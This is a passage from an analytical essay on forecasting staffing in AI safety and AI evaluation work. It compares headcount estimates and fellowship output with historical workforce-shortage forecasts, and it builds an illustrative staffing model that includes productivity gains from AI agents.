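| 300 growing at 28% | 629 | +1% |
| Naive benchmark: 300 and no growth | 300 | −52% |

All four readings were more accurate than an assumption of no growth. That is an easy benchmark for a field everyone expected to grow, and a simple trend is as accurate as the best of them. McAleese's post cites Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who put the field at about 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022. That implies growth of 27 percent a year, which takes 300 people to 618 by 2025. Another possible benchmark is to assume that safety staff remain a constant share of the AI industry. One of McAleese's readers guessed that the number of staff who make AI more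 capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. At 35 percent, 300 people become 738, which is 19 percent too high.

McAleese's assumed growth rate looks less accurate once the two counts are made comparable. The 2025 dataset includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the first count. If those organisations were already at their 2025 size in 2022, the field had about 400 technical staff that year and has since grown by only about 15 percent a year. That growth rate is too low, because many of these organisations have expanded. The curve McAleese fitted to the new data gives 21 percent. He therefore probably started from too small a number and assumed somewhat too much growth, and the two errors partly cancelled.

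If the number of staff grew from 620 by 21 to 28 percent a year, it would reach 1,000 between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028. The date on his chart therefore looks more accurate than the one in his conclusion.

About 240 of the technical staff in 2025 worked in organisations founded after 2022, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. A forecaster who had asked each organisation in 2022 about its hiring plans would have missed nearly two-fifths of the field. Extrapolating from past growth in the total number of staff avoids this problem, but only while new organisations keep appearing at the same rate as before.

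McAleese made no separate forecast for governance and other non-technical staff, whose number rose more than fivefold. Applying growth of 28 percent a year to all 400 people gives 839 in 2025, 24 percent below the new count. Some of the rise came from new public bodies, such as the European AI Office, to which he attributed 50 people, and some may have come from looser counting.

### Who the counts leave out

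A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had really counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics work on the subject without using the label. McAleese agreed, and said that he would not, for example, count at all a researcher who divides their time between new alignment methods and ordinary performance tests. The same critic pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list had only one, at Peking University.

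The company figures look low too. McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 in total. One reader thought that DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese replied that he had judged team sizes partly from published research and could be underestimating them. Engineers who build safeguards into products may publish nothing, so this method could miss them. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of company staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and wrote that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred at most, which is compatible with McAleese's 90 and also with three times as many.

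Some individual entries were too low and others too high. McAleese listed 10 people at the Berkeley centre, where his critic counted about 18. He gave the AI Security Institute 50 technical staff, and the institute now says it has more than 100. He listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of them were relevant. He also listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese had used an AI search tool to find organisations and then visited their websites, and he called the final figures intuitive guesses.

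Another reader noticed that McAleese had estimated the technical field of 2016 at fewer than 50 people when he wrote in 2022, but at more than 100 by 2025. The reader suggested that if present counts are equally incomplete, the field is 50 to 100 percent larger than McAleese thinks. It would then have 930 to 1,240 technical staff, and the forecast of 484 would be about half the true figure or less. McAleese answered that he had added organisations but had also changed his method, and now assumed that each organisation had its present size from its first year. That assumption raises the estimates for past years without identifying any missing people, so the reader's correction is probably too large. If both counts missed the same proportion of people, the growth rate would be unaffected.

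80,000 Hours made the other careful estimate of 2022, and its calculation shows how much academics matter. It combined three methods.

| Method | Technical staff (90% range) | Governance and strategy staff (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch, a database of the field | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Organisations plus a share of relevant academic work | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
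| McAleese's list with small changes | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

The charity took the geometric mean of the three figures in each column, which gives about 312 and 107. It published a total of 400, with a 90 percent range of 200 to 1,000. The method that allowed most fully for academics gave two to three times as many technical staff as the others. The charity's total is similar to McAleese's, but this is weak confirmation because his list was one of the three inputs.

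Until 19 December 2022, the charity had estimated 300 people, with a range of 100 to 1,500. The increase to 400 came from better estimation, not from hiring. The final range of 200 to 1,000 is too wide to give much indication of how fast the field grew. If the field had 1,000 people in 2022, it grew by less than 4 percent a year to reach the 2025 count, and if it had 200, it grew by 77 percent a year.

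Counts by research topic are no more precise. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) gives the number of full-time equivalents working on each line of research. Its range is 5 to 50 for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry.

No better count had replaced McAleese's by the spring of 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of everything its author could find on hiring in the field over about three years, lists a reasonably reliable 2026 headcount among the things someone should publish. The latest good estimate the author had found was from 2023.

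### What employers told MATS they needed

These headcounts and trends do not measure how many people employers want to hire. McAleese has suggested that a few thousand full-time staff might be the minimum needed to solve the problem, judging by the size of past technical projects. Like the health ministry's figure of 1,500 toxicologists, this is an estimate of need, not of the number of funded jobs.

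He also expected the number of posts and papers to grow as fast as the number of researchers. He based this on Lotka's law, which describes how unevenly researchers publish:

*people who publish X pieces = C / Xⁿ*

Here *C* is the number of people who publish once. With *C* at 80 and *n* at 2.3, which fitted six months of posts on a research forum, about 80 people wrote one post, 16 wrote two and 6 wrote three. Doubling *C* doubles each of these numbers, and so doubles total output. But this assumes that *n* stays constant, and so that newcomers will be as productive as the people already there. Employers doubt that they will be, at least without supervision.

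The best evidence of employers' views comes from MATS, a fellowship programme that places newcomers with experienced mentors for a few months of research. In May 2024, it published a report on the needs of technical safety teams. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for an update. The interviewer, John Teichman, called the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. Most of the interviews concerned technical work.

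The interviewees' main complaint was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations hire people who need little guidance, even when they have money for more staff. When choosing whom to hire, organisations trust a recommendation from a colleague they know far more than a degree or an interview. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules prevented it. An outsider who counted the hires these organisations wanted to make would mistake a shortage of approved posts for a shortage of people.

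MATS sorts researchers into Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an established line of research; Connectors, who create new lines of research; and Amplifiers, who manage projects and help others do research. Employers mostly wanted Iterators at the time of the interviews. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

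A reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in the 2024 report. Teichman replied that MATS had not expressly checked them. His impression was that the types had held up but the emphasis was shifting. Connectors had been less in demand before because most organisations had one founder with a new research agenda, which everyone else worked on. He thought the predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change" and proposed looking again in two years.

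They will be hard to score even then. "More valuable" could mean higher pay, more advertised posts or higher regard from managers, and MATS did not quantify any of these. Employers had also changed their emphasis within about eighteen months, less time than a master's degree often takes. MATS has an interest in the answers, because it trains the people these employers hire and asks for donations at the end of the report. Its main finding, a lack of supervisors, still seems credible because it is awkward for an organisation that trains junior staff.

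### Two thousand fellows a year

The supply of beginners has grown greatly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The acceptance rates come from the author's unpublished research. MATS is a little less selective. For its summer 2026 programme, it received about 2,200 applications, put about 600 people through to the last stage and made about 120 offers.

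The fellowships expect to produce about twice as many people in one year as McAleese found in the whole field in 2025. If those 1,100 jobs grow by 21 to 28 percent in a year, there will be 230 to 310 new posts. If 10 percent of staff also leave and employers replace them, there will be 340 to 420 openings in total, or one for every five to seven fellows. Experienced people from elsewhere will take some of these jobs.

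Studies of former fellows are much more encouraging. Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety. MATS reports the same figure for its alumni from before 2025. If 80 percent of the 2026 fellows also stayed, the field of about 1,100 people would have to more than double in a year to absorb the 1,600 to 2,000 who joined.

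Several things could explain the mismatch. Some people are counted more than once, because 21.5 percent of the alumni in Clay's data did at least one other fellowship, and 11 percent did one afterwards. Some fellows return to university and will not look for a job for years. The field may also be much larger than McAleese's count, or may have started growing faster.

The 80 percent figure is weak too. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools and no formal definition of working in AI safety. Clay called it directional. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to do so. If the profiles covered half of all alumni, and 40 percent of the other half were still in the field, the true figure would be 60 percent. About 4.5 percent of the sample, or 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

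MATS's 2025 alumni survey has similar limits. Among the 106 respondents whose year could be matched, 83 to 100 percent of each cohort said they worked at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying text puts the share at 50 to 80 percent or more. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

Even an exact figure for the employment of past fellows would be a poor guide to the prospects of the 2026 fellows. Earlier cohorts were small compared with the number of jobs, and they graduated before thousands of others had the same credential. Earlier graduates' employment was a poor guide for Americans who started doctorates in the late 1980s, too. To find out whether the field can absorb its fellows, someone would have to follow everyone who finishes in 2026, including those who leave the field, and record their jobs a year later. Comparing them with applicants who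 narrowly missed a place would also help, since some of the fellows would have found work in the field anyway.

### Scarce mentors, senior staff and auditors

A shortage of senior people is more plausible than a general one, though nobody has measured it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers are especially hard to find, as are heads of operations, who run an organisation's hiring, finance and administration. Advertisements for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employers' expectations. The review also cites a post by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at the large funder Coefficient Giving, who estimated that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. The review relies heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's staff, so its agreement with the MATS interviews is not independent support. Its author had also been in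 the field for only four months.

Mentors may be less scarce than claimed, at least for fellowships. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to be mentors for that programme, and 57 mentored 98 fellows. By 2026, MATS was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Many researchers are evidently willing to mentor for ten weeks, though MATS may have found some unsuitable. Employing a junior researcher is a much longer commitment, so fellowships can expand even if permanent jobs for their graduates do not.

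If every programme had between one and two fellows per mentor, as MATS does, 2,000 fellows would need at least 1,000 mentor positions a year. That is more than the number of technical staff McAleese counted in 2025. Other programmes probably give each mentor more fellows, or the same mentors supervise several cohorts a year.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, is the clearest recent example of an employer that has money to hire but says it can't find enough talented people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report relaying a Business Insider interview, says that METR offers salaries of up to $503,000. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that it could raise the money it needed and that the supply of talent limited its growth. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, compared with 31 in McAleese's count a year earlier.

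This is better evidence of a shortage than ISC2's survey of cybersecurity staff, because Barnes was talking about jobs that METR could pay for. It is still one employer's account. Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger, but that doesn't mean METR has that many open posts. The top salary also doesn't show how pay has changed or how long METR takes to fill a job. If METR will hire only people who already do this work well elsewhere, it will grow mostly by taking staff from other employers.

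Training programmes have begun to recruit experienced people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two new ones: a residency of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders, and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Meanwhile, the supply of newcomers is still growing. OpenAI started a safety fellowship in September 2026 that ends in February 2027.

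The newest shortage warning, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, November 2026), reported that there were too few qualified people to staff the independent bodies that several bills would require to check AI companies. A Massachusetts bill would require a yearly compliance audit and an evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said that very few people could answer the technical questions involved. Nat Purser, whose organisation designs standards for such audits, thought the problem was serious but not insurmountable.

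Nobody quoted in the article put a number on the shortage, and its size depends on how thorough the evaluations would be. If the law required three evaluations a year at each of five companies, and ten people spent two months on each evaluation, the work would take 25 full-time staff. If 50 people worked year-round on each company's evaluations, it would take 250, seven times METR's current staff. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is drafting a federal bill with similar audits, told Irwin that the government would do some of the work until enough independent auditors exist. If Congress adopts that arrangement, some of the early demand for staff will come from public agencies.

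## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The warning about AI auditors is easier to judge when compared with the older forecasts. The table lists the main ones by date and leaves out forecasts for future years.

| Forecaster | Interest in the result | Method | Years ahead | Prediction | Outcome | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician advisory committee, 1980 | None obvious | Supply minus the need judged by expert panels | 10 and 20 | Surplus of 69,750, then 144,700 | Supply about right; surplus impossible to measure | Unclear definition |
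| BLS, 1981 | None obvious | Industry model, mostly constant staffing shares | 9 | 28% of job growth in professional, technical and managerial work | 52% | Missed shift in demand |
| NSF, 1987 | Wanted a larger budget | Past degrees minus a fixed share of 22-year-olds | 23 | 692,000 too few bachelor's degrees | Surplus in many fields by 1992 | Unclear definition, then interest |
| Bowen and Sosa, 1989 | None obvious | Gap model | 8 to 13 | Four candidates for every five posts | In history, over three new PhDs for every two posts | Shocks to demand |
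| Atkinson, 1989 | Led a university and asked for fellowships | Gap model | Over 10 | 7,500 too few PhDs a year | Poor job market for PhDs in the 1990s | Shocks to demand |
| ITAA and Commerce Department, 1997 | ITAA represented employers | Survey; job openings minus degrees | 0 to 8 | 190,000 unfilled posts; 95,000 new workers needed a year | Faster growth than forecast, then a slump in 2001 | Omitted market adjustment |
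| Buerhaus and colleagues, and HRSA, 2000–02 | None obvious | Cohort model; licence counts | About 20 | Almost no growth in the number of nurses | Growth of about half | Omitted market adjustment |
| Pharmacy conference, about 2002 | Judged its own profession | Need judged by experts | 18 | Up to 157,000 too few pharmacists | Weak job market by the late 2010s | Unclear definition |
| BLS, four rounds ending 2016–24 | None obvious | Labour force, output and staffing models | 10 | Job growth of 6.5 to 10.8% | 3.6 to 13.2%; two forecasts too high, two too low | Shocks to demand |
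| IAPP, 2016 | Sells certificates | Count of organisations covered by a law | 2 | At least 23,500 officers in Europe | About 173,000 in 2019 | Unclear definition |
| McAleese, 2022 | None obvious | Growth curve | 3 | 484 technical staff | About 620 | Incomplete count |
| ISC2, 2024 | Certifies security staff | Survey of need | 1 | 4.76 million people missing | Impossible to measure | Unclear definition |
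| European Commission, 2024 | Was doing the hiring | Hiring plan | Under 1 | Over 140 staff at launch | Reached up to two years late | Slow hiring |

The forecasts of too few scientists, professors, nurses and pharmacists all exaggerated the shortage, though in different ways. Bowen and Sosa overestimated the number of posts for professors, while HRSA underestimated the supply of nurses. Forecasts of employment alone were more often too low, as with skilled jobs in the 1980s, programmers in the late 1990s and data protection officers. The accurate predictions each covered one side of the market (the supply of physicians in 1980 and the demand for nurses in 2020), and a forecaster can get one side right but still be badly wrong about the gap between supply and demand.

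### Four causes of error

Demand shocks are clearest in computing. Hira (2022), in *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage*, found that BLS overestimated the growth of computing and mathematical jobs more than threefold for 2000–10 and underestimated it more than twofold for 2010–20. BLS made the first projection during the dot-com boom and the second during an unusually slow recovery. The other causes were largely absent, since BLS had no stake in the answer, counted a defined group of jobs and did not subtract supply from demand. A forecast made in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, that the United States would have a large surplus of emergency physicians by 2030 may have the same problem. *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability* questions its assumptions of steady demand and low turnover. Demand shocks do not explain the nurse forecasts, which got demand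 about right.

The nursing forecasts were wrong because they left out market adjustment, and far more people entered the profession than the forecasters assumed. The same omission can produce a false forecast of decline. BLS expected the number of college teachers to fall in the 1980s because there would be fewer 18- to 24-year-olds. But according to Rosenthal, colleges enrolled more older students and a larger share of young people, and the number of teachers rose. The NSF looked at the same shrinking age group and predicted too few graduates. The privacy association's error came from misjudging how many organisations the law covered, not from leaving out market adjustment.

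The 1980 physician forecast is the best example of an unclear definition, because little else was wrong with it. Its supply figure was accurate, but nobody can check its surplus, because that depended on a panel's view of how much care people should get. ISC2's gap has the same defect. The nurse forecasts didn't have it, because a licence is easy to define and count.

The NSF, which was seeking a larger budget, stood to gain most directly from its forecast. Hira argues that businesses, universities and research agencies often steer these debates and benefit from a larger supply of scientists, while students and workers rarely have a formal voice. The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, had accepted the limits of forecasting but still warned of a "troubling decline" in the number of Americans training as scientists and engineers, as Agres reported in *US faces science shortage*.

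However, a forecaster's interest in the result is a poor predictor of the size or direction of the error, as the privacy association's low forecast showed. BLS and the nurse researchers had little to gain and still made large errors. At the NSF, interest probably explains the original arithmetic less well than it explains why the agency kept using the number after its own staff had criticised it.

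### Teitelbaum's five cycles

*Falling Behind?* (Teitelbaum, 2014) offers the most ambitious explanation of the American record. Teitelbaum identifies five cycles since the Second World War, each 10 to 20 years long. In each, influential people raise an alarm that the country has too few scientists, and the government responds with money or visas. The number of scientists grows quickly. A few years later, political interest or demand fades, and the newcomers face a poor job market. Their experience discourages younger students, which helps bring about the next alarm.

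The first cycle ran from 1948 to 1957, according to Kuehn's review of *Falling Behind?*. The second began when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and the third came with President Reagan's defence buildup in the 1980s. The last two were the technology boom of 1995–2005 and the expansion of biomedical research. Ivanchev (2019) notes in *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?* that the early alarms typically came from government and concerned the Soviet Union, while companies, universities and other private groups pushed the later ones.

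Extra money can leave scientists worse off, as happened in biomedical research. In 1991 the physicist Leon Lederman called for repeated doublings of federal research funding (Harris 2014, *Scientific booms and busts*). Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most biomedical research, between 1998 and 2003. Universities took on more doctoral students and temporary researchers, who then applied for grants of their own. When the budget stopped growing, there was not enough money for them all. By 2012 applicants were significantly less likely to win a major grant than before the doubling began. Teitelbaum, quoted in a Cato Institute review, writes that forecasts of "looming shortfalls" were part of the case for the money. The failed predictions of the late 1980s may therefore have helped to start another cycle.

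Teitelbaum's cycles begin with politics, unlike Freeman's cobweb, in which students respond to high pay. A forecast can therefore start one of Teitelbaum's cycles even when pay doesn't indicate a shortage.

His account fits some cases better than others. Pharmacy had an alarm, an expansion and then a weak job market, but nursing has so far had the alarm and expansion without a comparable bust. The cycles are also too irregular to be useful for forecasting, since a student gains little from knowing that a bust may come in five years or fifteen.

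Robert Atkinson (not the university chancellor associated with the 1989 forecast) rejects Teitelbaum's conclusion. He heads a think tank that gets much of its funding from the IT industry. Writing in Washington Monthly, he argues that the sceptics count too many graduates, because they include those in social science and health, and too few jobs, because they leave out hires that replace people who retire or leave. With both corrections, he says, there is roughly one graduate for each hire. He also cites research showing that the pay premium for skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) rose from about 22 percent in 1990 to 30 percent in 2012, after allowing for education and experience.

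By contrast, Hira's figures for 2016–21 show that pay after inflation fell by 0.4 percent in computing and mathematics and by 6.9 percent in engineering, while it rose by 4.5 percent for all full-time workers. Both sets of figures could be right because they cover different years. The rising premium suggests that demand for these skills grew faster than supply over two decades, but it does not show a shortage at any particular time. Hira's comparison with all workers also has a weakness, because the pandemic eliminated many low-paid jobs, which probably raised typical pay among those still employed.

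Some of the dispute is about who should benefit. Robert Atkinson accuses the sceptics of wanting to restrict immigration to keep wages high. The Cato Institute's reviewer thinks Teitelbaum gives more weight to American scientists' pay than to taxpayers and consumers, who gain when research costs less. These are fair questions about policy, but they do not affect whether the predicted shortages appeared. Holt (2015), in a review of *Falling Behind?*, objects on more practical grounds that the reports that forecast shortages may have made some sensible recommendations, such as better schooling, even if their forecasts were wrong.

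Harris points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf does come. Teitelbaum agrees, writing that past exaggeration does not show present concerns to be unwarranted. The history he recounts is a reason to ask for evidence of a shortage of AI evaluators, but it cannot settle whether there is one.

### Real shortages in particular fields

Teitelbaum also accepts that a specialty or region can be short of people while the country as a whole is not. Even sceptics concede that petroleum engineering is an example. In a shortage in the market sense, pay should rise and the number of graduates should follow. Hal Salzman, a Rutgers University professor who disputes claims of a general shortage, told Inside Higher Ed that this happened in petroleum engineering.

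In the early 2010s, the United States had shortages and surpluses of scientists and engineers at the same time. Universities had far more new PhDs than permanent posts. An engineering professor trained an average of 6.9 PhDs over a career. In 2011, only 38 percent of new chemistry PhDs found full-time jobs other than temporary research posts, down from 51 percent in 2008. Meanwhile, about 800 funded posts for systems engineers and other technical staff at the Department of Defense and its suppliers had been open for at least 90 days.

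The unemployment rate for electrical engineers jumped to 6.5 percent in early 2013, yet a government research institute reported a shortage of those with doctorates. Foreign engineers could not fill these posts because the work required US citizenship. One contractor needed only a dozen or so PhDs in each of several fields, including nuclear engineering, and still struggled to find enough citizens. Both accounts come from a set of only 18 interviews with recruiters, and another institute blamed its hiring trouble on salaries that could not match private ones. For some of these employers, low pay may have been as much of a problem as a lack of qualified people. Even so, the national figures would not have shown their difficulty, and an agency hiring AI evaluators under similar rules could have the same problem.

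Job adverts are harder to interpret. Anthony Carnevale of Georgetown University found that STEM jobs made up 11 percent of jobs for people with bachelor's degrees but 28 percent of adverts, and that STEM adverts stayed up longer. This could mean that employers cannot find people. Salzman suggested that employers who leave an advert up may instead be in no hurry to hire and willing to wait for an exceptional candidate.

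### Why these cases give no failure rate

The share of failures in the table doesn't show how often workforce forecasts fail, because people remember forecasts that were dramatic, influential or wrong. Suppose agencies made 200 forecasts and 10 failed badly. If historians wrote about all 10 failures and only two of the others, 83 percent of the forecasts they covered would be failures, although the true rate was 5 percent.

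The BLS record is a fairer sample, since it includes the successes. Rosenthal reviewed four sets of the Bureau's forecasts covering 1960 to 1995. The Bureau got the direction of change right for 72 to 84 percent of the occupations it could score, and its average error in the number of workers was 21 to 24 percent. When it got the direction wrong, it had usually predicted growth for an occupation that shrank.

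Even this record is incomplete, because categories changed so often that the Bureau could score only 76 of 162 occupations for 1960–75 and 132 of 687 for 1980–90. Occupations whose work is changing quickly are probably the most likely to be redefined and drop out of the evaluation, so the published scores may overstate how accurate the projections were.

Less famous forecasts of physician numbers were often reasonably accurate. *Physician supply forecast* compares several of them with later counts. A French forecast was 9.7 percent too high after six years, and one for eye doctors in Ontario was about 8 percent too high after ten. Two Australian forecasts were 3 and 7 percent too low after two and three years. All of these covered only supply, which is easier to forecast than the gap between supply and demand.

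Little-known forecasts can fail too. *Pitfalls encountered while projecting the future Israeli anesthesiologist workforce* reports that forecasts made in 2005 from estimates of need were too low. Surveys covered 711 anaesthesiologists in 2005 and 1,330 in 2021, and the population had grown faster than the forecasters expected.

The Netherlands has made routine forecasts since 2000 to decide how many family doctors to train. Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden (2013), in *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections*, tested the Dutch model against the number of doctors from 1998 to 2011. They gave the model the number of people who had actually entered training, which the forecasts had influenced, so that a forecast would not count as wrong merely because the government acted on it. Newspapers rarely report such evaluations, and nobody has assembled enough of them to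 say how often workforce forecasts fail.

### How AI safety differs from the older fields

Small occupations are harder to forecast than large ones. In the projections that Rosenthal reviewed, the average error was 26 to 32 percent for the smallest occupations (those with fewer than 50,000 or 100,000 workers) and 10 to 15 percent for the largest. McAleese counted only about 1,100 people in AI safety in 2025, so one employer that hired 110 people would enlarge the field by a tenth. Surveys are little help at this scale. Even among established sciences, the National Research Council complained in 2000, smaller samples had made it difficult to model small fields.

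Alignment and evaluation also depend on a handful of AI companies, governments and large donors for much of their funding. If one of them paid for 300 of 1,000 posts and halved its support, 150 people would lose their jobs at about the same time. Nursing is different because thousands of hospitals employ nurses, so one hospital's budget hardly affects national demand. Biomedical research is the closest precedent, because so many laboratories relied on the NIH.

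Short training should make forecasting easier. A research fellowship takes months rather than years, so a programme choosing how many beginners to admit needs to look only a year or two ahead and can correct mistakes quickly. But supply can overshoot just as quickly, and the surge of fellows in 2026 may be an example. Senior researchers still need years of experience, so the delays in training them are closer to those that produced swings in engineering.

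Alignment work is changing faster than most of the older occupations did. Nurses still need the same kind of licence they needed twenty years ago, but the priorities of the employers MATS interviewed had shifted in less than two years. A forecast could therefore get the number of alignment posts right and still lead people to train for the wrong ones.

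## Building a forecast of alignment and evaluation staffing

Many older forecasts started from counts of people or degrees. A forecast for alignment and evaluation staff can instead start from how much work somebody will pay for and how long that work takes. The example below uses this method to forecast evaluation staffing over two years. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

### From evaluations to people

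The number of people that a workload requires is

*staff needed = evaluations a year × hours per evaluation / (hours one person works in a year × productivity gain from AI)*

An evaluation here means one round of tests of one model for one kind of risk, such as help with cyberattacks. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and evaluators test every model for three kinds of risk. If each of the 60 evaluations takes 4,000 hours of staff time, the total is 240,000 hours a year, which would require 150 people working 1,600 hours each.

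Now suppose AI tools double the speed of 60 percent of the work. The hours that remain, as a share of the original total, are

*(1 − a) + a/s*

where *a* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it goes. With *a* at 0.6 and *s* at 2, 70 percent of the hours remain. The productivity gain is 1/0.7, or 1.43, and 105 people can do the work. If developers then start testing models during training as well as before release, the number of evaluations doubles to 120 and the staff needed to 210. The 40 percent of the work that AI does not speed up sets a floor. Even if AI did the rest instantly, 120 evaluations would take 120 people.

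Hours per evaluation matter as much as the number of evaluations, and at least one real figure can be compared with the invented 4,000. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week that is 1,100 hours, and 60 such assessments a year would take 41 people. METR used AI for some of the data analysis, so dividing these hours by a productivity gain would count the AI's help twice. The assessment relied on interviews and internal records and did not test a model for dangerous abilities. Such testing may well take longer. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so a forecaster who counted only paid contracts would have missed this work.

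To estimate demand rather than need, the forecaster should count only the evaluations that a law, contract or company policy requires and that somebody has budgeted for.

Alignment research fits the formula less well because companies and donors can start as many projects as they choose. Fifty projects of 6,400 hours each would take 200 people. But if employers have $60 million and each person costs $400,000, they can pay for only 150 people, enough for about 37 projects. A forecast of alignment staff is therefore better if it starts from budgets and uses the project calculation as a check.

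### Three limits on hiring

Supply is a stock that changes each year:

*staff next year = staff now − leavers + hires*

The number of people hired in a year is the smallest of three numbers: qualified applicants, funded vacancies, and the newcomers that mentors can take on (the number of mentors times the newcomers per mentor). The smaller of the last two is the field's absorptive capacity, which is the number of newcomers it can supervise and usefully employ in a year. Mentoring limits only junior hiring, so each role needs a separate calculation.

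Suppose the number of evaluations has just doubled to 120, but the field still has the 105 people it needed before: 60 juniors, 30 seniors, 5 managers and 10 operations staff. The new workload requires twice as many of each. Employers have money for 178 posts. Every year, 200 qualified juniors apply, but only 9 seniors, 2 managers and 12 operations staff do. Each year, a tenth of the staff leave, and each senior can take on one newcomer. No junior becomes a senior within the two years.

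| Role | Work requires | Funded posts | Staff at start | After one year | After two years | What limits hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 120 | 100 | 60 | 84 | 100 | Mentors, then money |
| Seniors | 60 | 50 | 30 | 36 | 41 | Qualified applicants |
| Managers | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Qualified applicants |
| Operations staff | 20 | 18 | 10 | 18 | 18 | Money |
| **Total** | **210** | **178** | **105** | **144** | **166** | |

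In the first year, 6 juniors leave, so 54 remain and 46 funded posts are vacant. The 30 seniors can mentor only 30 newcomers, so employers hire 30. In the second year, 8 of the 84 juniors leave, and 24 posts are vacant. The seniors, now 36, can mentor more newcomers than there are vacant posts, so funding now limits hiring.

After two years the field is short of 12 people in the market sense (9 seniors and 3 managers) and 44 compared with the workload. A training programme that doubled junior applicants to 400 a year would not change any figure in the table, but having 18 senior applicants a year instead of 9 would fill all 50 senior posts by the end of the second year. If every evaluation takes the same mix of people, 41 seniors out of the required 60 are enough for only 82 of the 120 evaluations.

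Even that is optimistic, because mentors spend time on newcomers. At 200 hours each, the 30 juniors hired in the first year would need 6,000 hours of mentoring, which is nearly the full-time work of four seniors for a year.

The table also leaves out pay, an omission that undermined many gap models. Suppose the 50 senior posts cost $300,000 each, or $15 million in total. Employers then raise senior pay by 20 percent for both current and new staff, and 12 seniors a year apply instead of 9. The same $15 million now pays for only 41 posts. After two years all 41 are full and the shortage of seniors has disappeared, but the field has only as many seniors as it would have had without the raise.

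### How much research AI agents already do

The productivity gain from AI is the hardest term in the forecast to predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, is the most detailed recent source. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with nobody stepping in, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate and the mix changed, so some of the increase may have come from researchers learning what to hand over.

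Delegating tasks to an agent saves a smaller share of a researcher's time than the agent's success rate, because the researcher must still instruct it and check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours, instructions and checking take half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task if the agent fails. At the October success rate of 46 percent, delegating takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours on average, a saving of 29 percent. At the March rate, the saving is only 6 percent. If instructions and checking took an hour and a half, delegating would be slightly slower than doing the task oneself, even at the October rate. They may well take that long in evaluation work, which needs careful checking because an overlooked error could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

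Agents' success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Running a standard test is probably more like monitoring a training run, and building a new test environment more like writing inference code. A forecaster should estimate *a* and *s* separately for each kind of task instead of applying one figure to a whole evaluation.

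The productivity term also needs a strict definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts staff as four times as productive with AI if their company would be equally well off with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour. This definition covers meetings and thinking as well as coding, and the post's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached four. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would have traded 40 percent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If such a team would be equally productive after the trade, AI multiplies productivity by 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the original figure of 150 evaluators falls to 90. But the question was hypothetical and concerned research teams rather than evaluators.

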